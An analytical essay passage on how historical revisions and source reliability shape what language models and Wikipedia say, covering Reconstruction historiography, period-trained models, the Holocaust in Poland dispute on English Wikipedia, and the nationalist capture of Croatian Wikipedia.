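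New publications shift the balance slowly. If historians publish 20 more revisionist texts every year and nobody defends the old view in print again, revisionist texts will make up half of the total after about 50 years. Repeating the new texts in the training data raises their share faster. Including them three times, as the Pile does with Wikipedia, raises it to 60/1,060, or 5.7 per cent, and including them fifty times raises it to half. The cutoff fixes the proportions as they stood on the day of collection, even though specialists may already have rejected the older view.

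Real models do better than this, because they use clues in the wording of a question and post-training can make them favor scholarly sources. Reconstruction is also an easier case now than it would have been in 1965, because the revised account has had sixty years to spread through textbooks and websites. A current chatbot will most likely answer a plain question about Reconstruction with something close to Foner's version.

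There are still two reasons for some concern. Polatsek notes that the Dunning School continues to shape what the American public remembers, and the public writes much of the web. American works published before 1931 are also out of copyright, so the Dunning School's main state histories are freely available in full to anyone assembling a dataset, while Foner's book is not. The concern is greater where a revision is recent and few people write about it, as with the 2010 report that lowered the estimated death toll for Dresden.

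### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

Models trained on no modern text at all take the problem to its extreme. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913, nearly 98 per cent of it from books in Harvard's library. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a model almost twice the size of TypewriterLM, trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931, including newspapers, periodicals and case law.

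Information from after the cutoff can leak even into these models. An early version of TypewriterLM could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to the journal of the House of Representatives. The library catalogue dates the whole series to 1789, the year it began, so recent volumes passed the date filter. An earlier version of Talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. Leaked values would be harder to notice than leaked facts, and Levine and colleagues concede that using a modern model to judge Talkie's answers during post-training inevitably shaped its behaviour.

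Nobody appears to have published a test of either model on Reconstruction. Both cutoffs fall within the Dunning School's heyday, so either model might produce an account of the period as a disaster brought on by black suffrage, though this is more likely for Talkie. TypewriterLM's collection consists mainly of nineteenth-century text, which probably includes Republican speeches and congressional reports from the 1860s and 1870s that defended the new governments. Its answer might therefore be more divided than a professor's would have been in 1913. The answer may also be poor, since even the model's better conversational version correctly recalled only 6 per cent of historical events from before its cutoff under the stricter scoring.

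Anyone who runs the test should specify whose answer they want. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions about the years 1831 to 1930, many of which name a particular kind of writer. One is about how far the British politician Thomas Macaulay was responsible for Western education in India, and it has to be answered as an Indian nationalist historian would have in 1922. One of the wrong answers comes from a British government report of 1882, which gives Macaulay much more credit. A comparable pair of questions about Reconstruction could ask for the views of a Columbia professor and a black newspaper editor in 1910. A model that gave the same reply to both would have learned the majority opinion of its period but not the dispute.

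Users may mistake the views in a period's surviving print for those of its whole population. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people discuss moral questions, such as whether a married woman should take a job if her husband could support her, with either GPT-5.5 or Talkie, a model trained on print from about a century ago. Before and after, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 after about twenty minutes with Talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5. The paper warns against treating a model like Talkie as evidence of what the population believed. The warning is especially relevant to Reconstruction because most Southern states had made it a crime to teach slaves to read, and the freed people left far fewer books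 than their former owners.

### Looking things up, dating the consensus, training again

Retrieval can correct a model's outdated knowledge however many old texts were in its training data. But it only helps if the software detects that a search is needed, and a model with outdated knowledge often shows no sign of uncertainty. In an example from Pęzik and colleagues, Llama 3.1 answered a question about lead in workers' blood using old American standards, without mentioning that stricter European limits had come into force.

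One promising approach is to detect outdated facts from a model's internal activity. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, trained a simple classifier on this activity in six models to predict whether a fact had changed since the cutoff. Given one changed fact and one unchanged fact, the classifier ranked them correctly 80 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Methods based on the model's confidence did little better than chance. Checking the fifth of answers that the classifier rated most likely to be outdated would have caught 63 per cent of the outdated ones.

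The classifier's training required facts with a known date on which the old answer stopped being true, such as who coaches a football team or heads a government. Historians replaced the Dunning School gradually, so that change has no such date. It also came long before the cutoff of any ordinary model, so a classifier that detects later changes would not be expected to flag it. For history, it would be safer for a model to search by default whenever a question asks for causes, responsibility or an overall judgment.

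A search can also return the wrong sources. The fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots repeated false claims both before and after it published corrections, so having the right page online is not enough. A system like *Lighthouse* can show a reader original documents, such as a South Carolina newspaper, but a white newspaper of 1874 would support Dunning's account. The reader also needs recent historians' work on those documents, and choosing among such sources is itself difficult, as Wikipedia's editors have found with the Holocaust in Poland.

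Dating a statement takes less effort than running a search. "Historians regard Reconstruction as a failed experiment in democracy" may become false without anyone noticing. With "Most historians had rejected the Dunning School by the late 1960s, and Foner's 1988 book is still the usual starting point", the reader can see how old the information is and has something to check. The date should be that of the scholarship, because models are unreliable about their own cutoff dates. Grok 4's stated cutoff was November 2023, a year earlier than the one its developer gave, and the cutoff stated by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was off by almost three years. Telling a model today's date is only a partial fix. When van Adrichem and colleagues did so, the models' answers gave the updated year 95 per cent of the time, but their verb tenses matched it in under 2 per cent of cases.

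Retraining changes a model most thoroughly, but it is also the most expensive option. It can make the model forget things it knew, and a new crawl collects the old copies again along with the new pages. Better removal of duplicates would help, as would deliberately repeating good recent work, which the Pile showed to be effective. But a developer who repeats some historians fifty times is deciding which side of an argument the model will learn, and should at least publish the list of what was repeated.

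### When the newer account is the worse one

All of these remedies favour recent work, which can reflect fashions in history departments or a government's rewriting of the past. In 1913 the recent, professional, archive-based scholarship on Reconstruction was the Dunning School's. John R. Lynch, a former slave who had represented Mississippi in Congress, published *The Facts of Reconstruction* that year to contradict it. A model that favoured new academic work would have reproduced the Dunning School's account rather than Lynch's, and so would a model that reported the consensus.

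Recency is therefore a reason to examine a new account, but not to believe it. A new account is more credible if it explains what the old one got wrong, using evidence that a hostile reader can check. Du Bois's point about the constitutions met that standard in 1910, when he was almost alone. It also matters whether historians were free to disagree. The revision of the 1960s owed a good deal to the civil rights movement, and politics influenced which questions historians asked. But the revision's opponents kept their posts and could publish replies, and in the 1970s historians who shared its values argued that Reconstruction had changed much less than the revisionists supposed. An account that prevails because a ministry rewrote the textbooks and dismissed dissenters has not faced such open criticism. A model should report that change as an act of government, however recent it is.

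Even under this policy, a model in 1913 could at best have reported what most historians believed, added that Du Bois and Lynch disputed it, and mentioned the state constitutions that Democrats had kept. That answer would have been incomplete, but a reader could have followed it to the evidence. The drawback of the policy is that deniers also present themselves as lone dissenters with documents. Telling Du Bois from Irving requires reading the documents they cite, and Du Bois described his accurately.

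## The Holocaust in Poland on English Wikipedia: how to weigh sources

Few encyclopedia readers check the footnotes against the documents. On Wikipedia, they rely on volunteers, many of whom write under pseudonyms and have no training in the subject. These editors argue about wording and sources on each article's talk page, and some of the most bitter arguments concern the Holocaust in Poland. The site keeps all these discussions, along with every past version of each article.

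Nazi Germany murdered about three million Polish Jews. For decades after the war, the dominant account in Poland was that most other Poles were appalled and that many risked their lives to help. Later research has supported only part of this account. Some Poles did hide Jews at great risk, but others betrayed or killed them, and historians have found antisemitism in every part of Polish society, including the resistance. The best-known case is Jedwabne, where Polish townspeople murdered their Jewish neighbours in July 1941. Jan Gross described the massacre in *Neighbors* (2000), and the Institute of National Remembrance, a state historical agency, confirmed that Poles did the killing. Most historians accept Gross's basic findings but disagree about details. Polish nationalists took the book as an attack on the nation.

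The governing Law and Justice party shared that view, and in early 2018 parliament passed a law that made falsely blaming the Polish nation for Nazi crimes punishable by prison. Parliament dropped the criminal penalties that June, after protests from Israel and the United States, but still allowed civil suits.

### Neutrality, due weight and reliable sources

Wikipedia's policy on disputes is neutrality, but the meaning of neutrality has changed. Larry Sanger, who co-founded the site, wrote in a January 2002 draft that no article should "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". Under the later version, editors must represent all significant published views "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". Sanger prefers the old principle that Wikipedia should not take sides. The old wording is worse for events that some people deny. If an article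 on the Armenian genocide may not imply that either side is right, it will always create false balance.

"Proportionately" refers to what Wikipedians call due weight, which means that a view gets space according to its standing in reliable published sources, regardless of how many editors or members of the public hold it. Under Wikipedia's reliable sources guideline, editors should cover the majority view and any significant minority views found in such sources. The verifiability policy requires a published source even when an editor is certain that something is true. It also says that where reliable sources disagree, the article should give each side its due weight.

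Under these rules, an article's content depends heavily on which sources editors accept as reliable. If some editors persuade the others to accept a weak book, the neutrality policy requires them to give its view space in the article. People who want to change the article's account of the history therefore have good reason to argue about sources first.

### Real books, false claims

In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, Grabowski and Klein (2023) accused a group of editors of distorting this history for years. Jan Grabowski, of the University of Ottawa, studies relations between Jews and Poles during the war. Shira Klein, a historian at Chapman University, has taught students to edit Wikipedia. They examined 25 articles and nearly 300 related pages, including talk pages, noticeboards and disciplinary cases, and interviewed editors. They named eleven accounts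 that they said had promoted a Polish nationalist version of events. Together these accounts had written 67 per cent of the text of "History of the Jews in Poland".

One of their examples concerns Stawiski, a town in north-eastern Poland that the Soviet Union occupied in 1939. In 2011 an editor known as Poeticbent, using a second account, wrote that a Jewish militia there had rounded up Polish families for deportation to Siberia. He cited works by Alexander Rossino, Dov Levin and Yitzhak Arad. The works are genuine, but none mentions Jewish militiamen in Stawiski. Arad's passage is about a Lithuanian town some 240 miles away and does not say that the militiamen were Jewish. To find this out, a reader had to obtain three publications and look up the pages.

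In another case, an editor quoted a source's actual words but left out an important qualification. In 2019 an account called Tatzref added that, according to the historian Łukasz Krzyżanowski, "a relatively large number of properties" had been returned to Jews after the war. Krzyżanowski had written that survivors regained "the possession, and not ownership" of these properties, in an essay about how hard it was for them to recover anything. Editors removed and restored the sentence for two weeks. The problem would have been hard to see without reading the essay, and an administrator, one of the experienced volunteers who can lock pages and block users, eventually took out Krzyżanowski's name but left the claim, with the comment "Sorry, I don't see the problem."

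A third example concerns the origin of a number, because a poorly sourced number looks more credible each time another book repeats it. The article on Poles who rescued Jews stated that the Germans had executed thousands of Poles solely for this, and cited a 1989 collection of testimonies edited by Richard Lukas. Research from the 1980s and 1990s had put the number nearer 800, and historians have since lowered it. Two pages after his own estimate of those killed, Lukas offers an "informed estimate" that Poles at one point sheltered as many as 450,000 Jews. Grabowski and Klein traced that figure to a writer who produced a propaganda brochure in 1968, during an antisemitic campaign by the communist government.

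Grabowski and Klein's own article needs weighing too. Grabowski has a stake in the dispute, since organisations subsidised by the Polish state had backed a civil suit against him, and several of the footnotes cite his own research. He and Klein did not choose their 25 Wikipedia articles at random, so the examples cannot show what proportion of Wikipedia's text on the subject is wrong. One of their arguments is also weaker than they suggest. They dispute the claim that Poles hid hundreds of thousands of Jews by pointing out that no more than about 30,000 survived in occupied Poland. But the Germans caught and killed many people in hiding, so the number hidden could have been larger than the number who survived. However, the article links nearly every charge to a dated edit, and anyone can compare the edit with the book it cites.

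Bad footnotes alone are not enough to justify the word "intentional" in Grabowski and Klein's title. In the Irving case, the judge inferred intent from errors that all favoured the same side and from evidence of what Irving knew. Grabowski and Klein document one-sided errors at length, though in examples they selected. They show what editors knew less often, and they concede that Piotrus, an editor they criticise heavily, probably did not know how poor one of his preferred authors was.

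### The editors' answer

The accused editors believed they were applying the rules. Grabowski and Klein, their accusers, quote them mostly from the original disputes and may not have chosen the editors' best arguments, but readers can still find a coherent defence in the quotations.

Wikipedia editors who defended the contested works argued first that they were scholarly. Volunteer Marek described a collection of essays on Polish-Jewish relations as "an academic source" that "easily qualifies for reliability", although the collection's editor ran the press that published it. Piotrus made a weaker claim about Ewa Kurek, a writer who had described life in the Warsaw ghetto as a round of parties, saying that she was not "too unreliable to be cited for uncontroversial facts". That principle is reasonable in itself, since a bad historian can still get a date right. But to apply it, the editors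 would have to agree on which facts were uncontroversial, and they agreed on very little.

Piotrus also argued that there were two groups of scholars of Polish-Jewish history, each highly critical of the other, and that a neutral article should say so. This would be correct if the groups had comparable evidence. He was discussing a letter attacking Antony Polonsky, a leading historian of Polish Jews. A journal had rejected the letter, and its author had then posted it on another journal's website. The criticism stayed in Polonsky's Wikipedia biography for seven years.

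The editors had a better case when they complained about their opponents. The most active opponent, Icewhiz, had exposed serious falsehoods, but Wikipedia banned him for harassing other editors outside the site, and he apparently came back under many false names. The group could therefore dismiss almost any newcomer who disagreed with them as Icewhiz or his agent, and they were sometimes right. But anyone can check whether a footnote supports a sentence, regardless of who raised the question.

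Volunteer Marek also pointed to a 2019 ruling by Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of volunteers that hears the worst disputes. The committee had banned him from the subject for his behaviour towards other editors, then lifted the ban after fourteen months. "Essentially, the committee did not find anything wrong with my edits," he wrote, but it had not ruled on whether they were accurate.

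### A ruling on conduct

Grabowski and Klein published their article in February 2023, and Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee opened a new case on 13 March. *World War II and the history of Jews in Poland* (Bri, 2023), a report in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost, quotes an arbitrator who spoke of a "scholarly rebuke". The case covered only the conduct of named editors.

The committee announced its decision on 20 May. According to Bri's *World War II and the history of Jews in Poland final decision*, it acknowledged acting in response to the article but declined to judge either the historical facts or the article's account of them. It barred three editors from the subject. The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2023) names them as Volunteer Marek, My very best wishes and François Robere. According to The Forward's *Wikipedia disciplines editors in Holocaust distortion dispute*,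 Robere had been trying to correct the distortions, and the committee barred him for incivility. All three could appeal after a year. A majority of the committee voted against banning Volunteer Marek from the whole site.

During the case the committee also blocked the account GizzyCatBella, after concluding that it belonged to Jacurek, an editor whom administrators had blocked in 2011. Grabowski and Klein had listed both names, so the eleven accounts they listed belonged to at most ten people.

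The committee has long left the content of articles to editors, for good reason. Its dozen elected volunteers have no special expertise in Polish history, and giving the committee the power to declare the correct version would give factions a reason to try to take it over. A nationalist group did gain control of the administrators' posts on the Croatian Wikipedia and used them to silence critics.

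Klein said the ruling had "entirely missed the mark" and summed up its message as "There's no problem with falsifying the past; just be nice about it." In Chapman University's *Ruling on Wikipedia’s Distortion of Holocaust History Lacks Depth*, she also called the site's defences against disinformation "scarily ineffective". Her criticism is strongest on the misuse of sources, because the committee's own statement of principles treated source manipulation as a matter of conduct. Readers can see that three works cited on Stawiski do not mention a Jewish militia there without settling how Poles behaved under the occupation. Mr Justice Gray made similar findings about Irving. A committee could do the same with help from historians, whom Klein wanted Wikipedia to consult.

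The committee tightened its rules on sources in 2023. In 2019 it had told editors working on antisemitism in Poland to use only peer-reviewed journals and academic books from reputable publishers, but that rule was hard to enforce. In January 2021 an editor, Buidhe, reported Volunteer Marek for restoring banned sources. The administrators excused him and warned her, saying she should have discussed it with him more first. Under the 2023 version, once anyone removes a source that is not a peer-reviewed article, an academic book from a reputable publisher or an article from a reputable institution, nobody may restore it until other editors agree.

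This is an improvement because the person who wants to use a weak source now has to argue for it. But it sorts sources by where they were published, so it would still allow most of the techniques that Grabowski and Klein describe.

| Technique | Example | Does the 2023 rule stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Citing an anonymous online essay | "Mark Paul", the pseudonym of one or more writers | Yes, once somebody removes it |
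| Citing a poor book from a good press | Lukas's *The Forgotten Holocaust*, from the University Press of Kentucky | Probably not |
| Citing a good work that lacks the claim | Stawiski | No |
| Cutting a quotation short | Krzyżanowski on property | No |
| Rewording a banned source without naming it | Tatzref's paragraph on claims for Jewish property, which closely followed Mark Paul | Only if somebody recognises the text |

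### Ten reports, or one report ten times

A publisher's name is a rough substitute for judging the source itself. Readers can better judge how much weight to give a single report by considering how much its author knows about the subject, how close the author was to the events, and what the author stood to gain. Whether several reports should persuade readers more than one depends on how independent the reports are.

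A count of opinions can mislead because it ignores expertise. Piotrus wrote that Lukas's *The Forgotten Holocaust* had "a number of positive reviews, and a single dissenting critical review". David Engel, an eminent historian of the Holocaust, wrote the dissenting review, which took thirteen pages to show that Lukas had invented facts and ignored archives. Most of the favourable reviews ran to a page or two, and the reviewers included a graduate student and several people who were not historians. Grabowski and Klein also rely on a count when they contrast Lukas's 82 mentions on Wikipedia with his modest total on Google Scholar, which they call more objective. The Google Scholar count is better because scholars do most of the citing, but citation counts can mislead too, and in 1913 they would have favoured Dunning over Du Bois on Reconstruction.

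A source's closeness to events has to be judged separately for each claim it is used to support. *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (Sand, 2026) describes the diary of Setsuko S., a Japanese schoolgirl who wrote in August 1944 about the mass suicide of Japanese civilians on the island of Saipan. She was in the Japanese countryside, copying from a Japanese newspaper that had embellished American press reports. Historians would call her diary a primary source, and it is first-hand evidence of what propaganda did to a patriotic sixteen-year-old, but it is poor evidence of what happened on Saipan.

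A source's motive matters most when it publishes something against its own interest. Grabowski and Klein say the Institute of National Remembrance has become an agency for clearing Poland's reputation. Yet the lower estimates of how many Poles died for helping Jews come from volumes the Institute published in 1997 and 2019. An agency with that purpose would have preferred a higher number, so its lower one deserves more trust than the same figure from a neutral body. A flat ban on the Institute's publications would exclude that evidence.

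Independence can be put into arithmetic. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each report changes them by a ratio:

odds afterwards = odds before × *P*(report | claim true) / *P*(report | claim false).

Suppose the odds that a claim is true start at 1 to 100, and a report of it is twice as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. Ten independent reports multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, raising them to about 10 to 1 in favour, a probability of 91 per cent. Now suppose that nine of the ten writers copied the first. Once the first report existed, the copies would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so they don't change the odds. All ten reports together only double the odds, which gives the claim a probability of about 2 per cent.

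In practice, writers usually do some checking and some copying. Suppose that someone who investigates will report the claim 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 40 per cent if it is false, and that each of the nine later writers is as likely to copy the first as to investigate. Each later report then appears with a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false. Together, the ten reports multiply the odds by 2 × (9/7)⁹, or about 19, which raises the claim's probability to 16 per cent. If all ten writers had investigated independently, their reports would have multiplied the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

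According to Grabowski and Klein, Jakub Berman, who ran the Polish security services, made up the estimate that three million non-Jewish Poles died in the war. He did so in 1946 to make Polish and Jewish losses look equal. A year earlier, an official estimate had put the deaths of all Polish victims other than Jews at 1.8 million, and recent work puts ethnic Polish deaths at about two million. If Grabowski and Klein are right, a hundred books that take the three million figure from one another provide only a single, unreliable piece of evidence.

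### Why a model tends to count copies

In pretraining, every copy of a document counts separately, so ten copies of a sentence influence the model about ten times as much as one. Ten historians who reached the same conclusion in ten archives would have about as much influence as ten websites that pasted the same paragraph. Pretraining doesn't record who copied from whom, although the strength of the evidence depends on it. If each independent source doubles the odds that a claim is true, ten of them multiply the odds by 1,024, while ten copies of one source only double them.

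How often a claim appears is still some evidence that it is true, because people tend to repeat what others have checked. But software that removes duplicates looks for matching text, so it would not catch Tatzref's rewording of Mark Paul, a translation, or Berman's figure of three million repeated in a new sentence. Governments can exploit repetition by having many outlets carry the same script, as China's does.

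A model may also have learned from an old version of an article that editors have since corrected. For fifteen years, until editors removed the claim in 2019, a Wikipedia article falsely stated that the Germans had killed 200,000 non-Jewish Poles in a giant gas chamber at a camp in Warsaw. Llama 3.1's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is May 2019, some months before the main correction. That date is an average over many articles and does not show which version of this one the model learned, but it makes the false version a serious possibility. Press reports can also be out of date. In May 2023 The Forward still wrote that Polish law had criminalised accusations of complicity since 2018, almost five years after parliament had repealed the penalties.

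Retrieval may not solve the problem, because a model with the pages in front of it can still weigh them poorly. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein gave models disputed questions with real web pages that supported opposite answers, then altered the pages to see what changed the models' answers. Relevance to the question had a large effect, while scientific references and a neutral tone, which people look for, had little. Denial sites do well on relevance, because a page devoted to whether there were gas chambers at Auschwitz is more relevant to that question than a general history of the camp.

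In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Jakob Schuster, Vagrant Gautam and Katja Markert found that when two sources contradicted each other, the models they tested generally preferred a government or a newspaper to a private person or a social media account. That is a sensible default for many questions, but a poor one when the government is a party to the dispute. The preference was also fragile, because repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse it, even though all the copies were in the prompt.

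A system that searches the web could do better by tracing each claim to its earliest source and treating pages that share a source as one when it weighs the evidence. For the number of Poles killed for helping Jews, it might then find one group of pages that depends on Lukas and another that depends on the Institute's research. It would still miss unacknowledged copying. Telling readers that a figure goes back to a 1968 brochure is also more useful than listing ten links, because they learn what to distrust.

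### Two historians and their chatbots

Historians have begun to report how chatbots handle sources that the historians know well. In *The Presence of Absence* (2026), Lorna Waddington of the University of Leeds describes asking ChatGPT when *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938, was published. ChatGPT named the publisher, Julius Streicher, as the author instead of Ernst Hiemer. In the same session, it pointed her to a mention of the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary, which she checked and found to be real. In a later session, it wrote that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In a third, it recommended as a scholarly resource a neo-Nazi edition with a tribute to Streicher as a martyr.

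The neo-Nazi edition shows a clear failure to weigh sources, since it was highly relevant to the question but its preface made the editors' motive obvious. The diary reference was a genuine lead, which is a reason not to dismiss chatbots altogether. Waddington could tell the lead from the errors only because she already knew the subject, and she observes that such failures are visible only to "the people who least need the tool".

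She argues that training data is an archive, shaped like any other by decisions about what to record and digitise, and that models reproduce its gaps in fluent prose. Her best evidence comes from June 2025, when she asked four leading models about effective forest management and all four left out Indigenous practices, which mainstream research documents extensively. A newer model did the same in March 2026. She has seen related failures in seven chatbots from different companies and concludes that they are not bugs that a patch will fix. Agreement among seven products is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their developers collect much of the same web text. But that overlap fits her explanation, since models that share an archive would be expected to share its gaps.

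Jordan Sand, who teaches Japanese history at Georgetown University, tested three chatbots by asking what Setsuko had written in her diary about Saipan. His translation of the diary is not online. DeepSeek correctly replied that it knew of no public record of such a diary. Gemini and ChatGPT made one up. Gemini's version made Setsuko a typist on the island and opened with "Now begins our cave life", a line from an unidentified Japanese soldier's diary that popular accounts of the battle often quote.

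Sand calls this the "lowest common denominator problem", in which chatbots rely on the most popular sources and drown out rarer voices. The borrowed line supports him, since the model filled a gap with the most widely copied text available. But no chatbot could have reported what was in a diary it had never seen, so the test mainly shows that two of them invented an answer when they should have said they had no information. Finding out whether models neglect primary sources would require asking about diaries that are online but rarely quoted. Sand himself hesitates to generalise from such a quick search.

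A single trial can prove that a chatbot may link to neo-Nazi propaganda, which is worth knowing, but it can't show how often this happens. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, companies change them without notice, and historians are more likely to write about a session that went wrong. Even if Waddington's three sessions were a fair sample, one bad link in three would be compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 91 per cent. If the same question produced 33 such links in a hundred new sessions, the range would narrow to between 24 and 43 per cent. Testers would also need to record the model's version and decide beforehand what counted as an error.

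## Croatian Wikipedia and Russia's Ruwiki: how an encyclopedia's history is taken over

On English Wikipedia, neither side in the dispute over Poland managed to shut the other out. On the Croatian edition, one faction did so for about a decade because it held the posts with the power to block other editors. In Russia, a former head of the local Wikimedia association copied the Russian edition to a new site, Ruwiki, where editors changed it to suit Russian law. A faction that takes over an edition from within keeps Wikipedia's name and readers. A copy has to attract its own readers, but Wikipedia's volunteers cannot remove the people who run it.

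### How a few administrators took control

Each of Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions largely governs itself. Its volunteers write the rules and choose the officials. Besides administrators, these include "bureaucrats", who can appoint and remove administrators, and "checkusers", who can see the internet addresses behind accounts, which helps them catch one person posing as several. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that runs the sites, rarely intervenes.

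Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2024), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, reconstructed the Croatian takeover from interviews with editors. The edition's founders gradually left between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. For a time the leader of this group was practically the only active bureaucrat, so anyone who wanted a post needed that person's favour. Another member set up private channels on Discord and Telegram, where the group agreed on its position before presenting it on the site. The same administrator brought in friendly colleagues, including two checkusers, one of whom later fabricated data to clear that administrator of abuse. The group also used fake accounts to rig administrator elections. From about 2011 it controlled appointments, blocks and the main means of detecting cheating.

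Few written rules constrained the group. As late as June 2021, the page on administrators gave no procedure for removing one, and the edition had no blocking policy. The group cited rules when they were useful. One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias, saying this broke a policy against hate speech. Others repeatedly deleted edits on gay rights over points of style. An editor told Kharazian and colleagues that the administrators behaved "like medieval lords", and many potential opponents stopped editing. The Foundation later concluded that the group apparently consisted of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*.

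### Jasenovac becomes a labour camp

The Ustaše, a Croatian fascist movement, ruled the Independent State of Croatia as a Nazi puppet state from 1941 to 1945 and massacred hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. More than 83,000 people died in their camp at Jasenovac. Lists of named victims range from about 84,000 people, compiled at the Jasenovac memorial in Croatia, to about 89,000, compiled in Belgrade. These totals are close even though researchers in Croatia and Serbia have opposite political incentives. Officials in Serbia still repeat a figure of 700,000, which the evidence cannot support.

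Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian Wikipedia called Jasenovac a "collection and labour camp". The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a "concentration and extermination camp". In *Croatian-language Wikipedia*, Milekić (2018) reported that the Croatian administrators defended "collection camp" because it was the Ustaše's own term. He compared the term to the Nazi practice of describing deportation to the death camps as "resettlement to the East".

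The article relied heavily on a book by Igor Vukić, the secretary of a society that promotes a different history of the camp. The society says that about 1,500 people died at Jasenovac under the Ustaše, mostly of illness, and that the communists turned it into a camp for mass murder after the war. The Wikipedia article cited newspaper reviews of Vukić's book, without page numbers. It gave the deniers' low estimates the same weight as those of professional historians. A reader who averaged 83,000 and 1,500 would have put the death toll at about half of what it was.

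Other articles played down the United Nations court's convictions of Croats for crimes in the wars of the 1990s. For a few months, the article on Gdańsk stated that Poles had committed genocide against the German minority before Germany invaded in 1939. Anyone could easily have refuted this claim from a standard history, so its survival is a sign of how few independent editors were left.

### Why appeals failed, and what ended the takeover

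*Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an account in The Signpost, reports that editors began to complain in about 2007 and the press in 2010. On the site, the administrators judged complaints about their own conduct. In 2013, critics opened a request for comment, a public discussion on Meta-Wiki, the central site for volunteers from all editions, but it failed to remove the group. Wikipedia's tradition of local self-government favoured the people in office, and few outsiders could read the disputed articles. The Foundation was also slow to act. Jan Eissfeldt, its head of trust and safety, told Smallbones that it "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks" of running separate editions for closely related languages.

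In November 2020 another request for comment ended in a global ban on Kubura, the group's leader. One participant said Kubura had an "army of socks", using Wikipedia's slang for fake accounts. Outsiders can assess evidence of fake accounts without reading Croatian or knowing anything about the Ustaše. Many of the other administrators also lost their posts, mostly through volunteers' efforts.

The Foundation then commissioned an assessment from an outside expert, a native speaker who remained anonymous, presumably to avoid harassment. The expert began work in February 2021, and the Foundation published the assessment that June. A third of it documents the bias through findings and case studies. The expert concluded that an organised and ideologically aligned group had taken control of the project's institutions and deflected complaints by bullying and discrediting those who made them.

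The assessment traced the capture partly to a decision in 2002 and 2003 to set up separate Bosnian, Serbian and Croatian editions alongside the existing Serbo-Croatian one, although their speakers understand one another. Editors then divided among the editions by political outlook, and each edition lost people who would have challenged its majority. The expert recommended that the Croatian editors rebuild their rules, choose administrators jointly with the sister editions, and consider reuniting with them. By July 2022 the new administrators had adopted basic rules on their own conduct, but a policy on blocking users was still only a proposal that October.

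### Why Croatian and not Serbian?

The Serbian and Bosnian editions went through the same split and no faction seized them, so the split cannot be the whole explanation. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people between April and October 2022 to find out why the Croatian edition was different. Five edited the Croatian Wikipedia, four the Serbian and one the English, and five had roles that covered many editions. The researchers labelled the transcripts line by line, grouped the labels into themes, and checked the themes against machine translations of editors' discussions. They proposed three factors to explain the difference.

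One factor was how attractive a target each edition seemed. The Croatian and Serbian editions had readers who were drawn to nationalist stories, and each reached about four million devices a month, compared with two million for the Serbo-Croatian edition and one million for the Bosnian. A Serbian editor described the Serbo-Croatian edition as "a place for outcasts".

The Serbian edition let newcomers into positions of power more readily than the Croatian edition did. One of its founders recalled making people administrators after a month of editing and bureaucrats after two. Another editor described its balance of liberals and right-wingers as "really like 50-50". The Serbian edition had also written down more of its rules, including a procedure for removing administrators. It required that voters' accounts had been active for at least three months, which made elections harder to rig. A registered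 association, Wikimedia Serbia, attracted further outside scrutiny.

This account is plausible but hard to test. The Serbian edition was more open and had more formal rules and more editors, so comparing it with the Croatian one cannot separate the effects of these differences. The lack of rules may also have resulted partly from the capture, since administrators with unlimited power had little reason to limit it. None of the researchers spoke the languages fluently, and two former administrators said to have led the takeover did not reply to them. A reviewer in The Signpost (2024) pointed out that the findings rest on a single case of capture.

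Kharazian and colleagues mention similar complaints elsewhere. On the Azerbaijani Wikipedia, editors reported that administrators misused blocks and made decisions in private chat groups, and they linked this to distorted articles on the Armenian genocide. That case ended in 2019 when one administrator was removed, but an official acknowledged that this had not solved the problem.

More recent events make the Serbian edition look less healthy. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that on 30 March 2026 the Foundation banned at least six of the edition's administrators and most active editors from all Wikimedia sites. The 2021 assessment had already warned of nationalist bias there, and in 2024 the Serbian magazine Vreme pointed to articles on the Yugoslav wars that seemed influenced by nationalist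 rhetoric. But an experienced editor told Bluerasberry and colleagues that the six included both supporters and opponents of the government and did not appear to act together. If so, divided leadership may have kept any one faction from taking over but not made the articles accurate. The Foundation published no reasons for the bans, so outsiders have no good way to judge.

### From the razor blade to Ruwiki

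In early 1954 the publishers of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia wrote to subscribers, recommending that they use scissors or a razor blade to cut pages 21 to 24 and a portrait out of Volume V and replace them with the enclosed pages, Time reported. The old pages honoured Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, as "the great son of the Georgian people", according to Abraham Brumberg, who edited an American government journal on communism. Beria had fallen from power in July 1953 and, according to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the United States, was executed the same year. The new pages contained material on the Bering Sea and Strait. The publishers could not alter the copies in people's homes themselves, so they had to tell every subscriber what they wanted removed, and anyone who ignored the letter still had the original pages.

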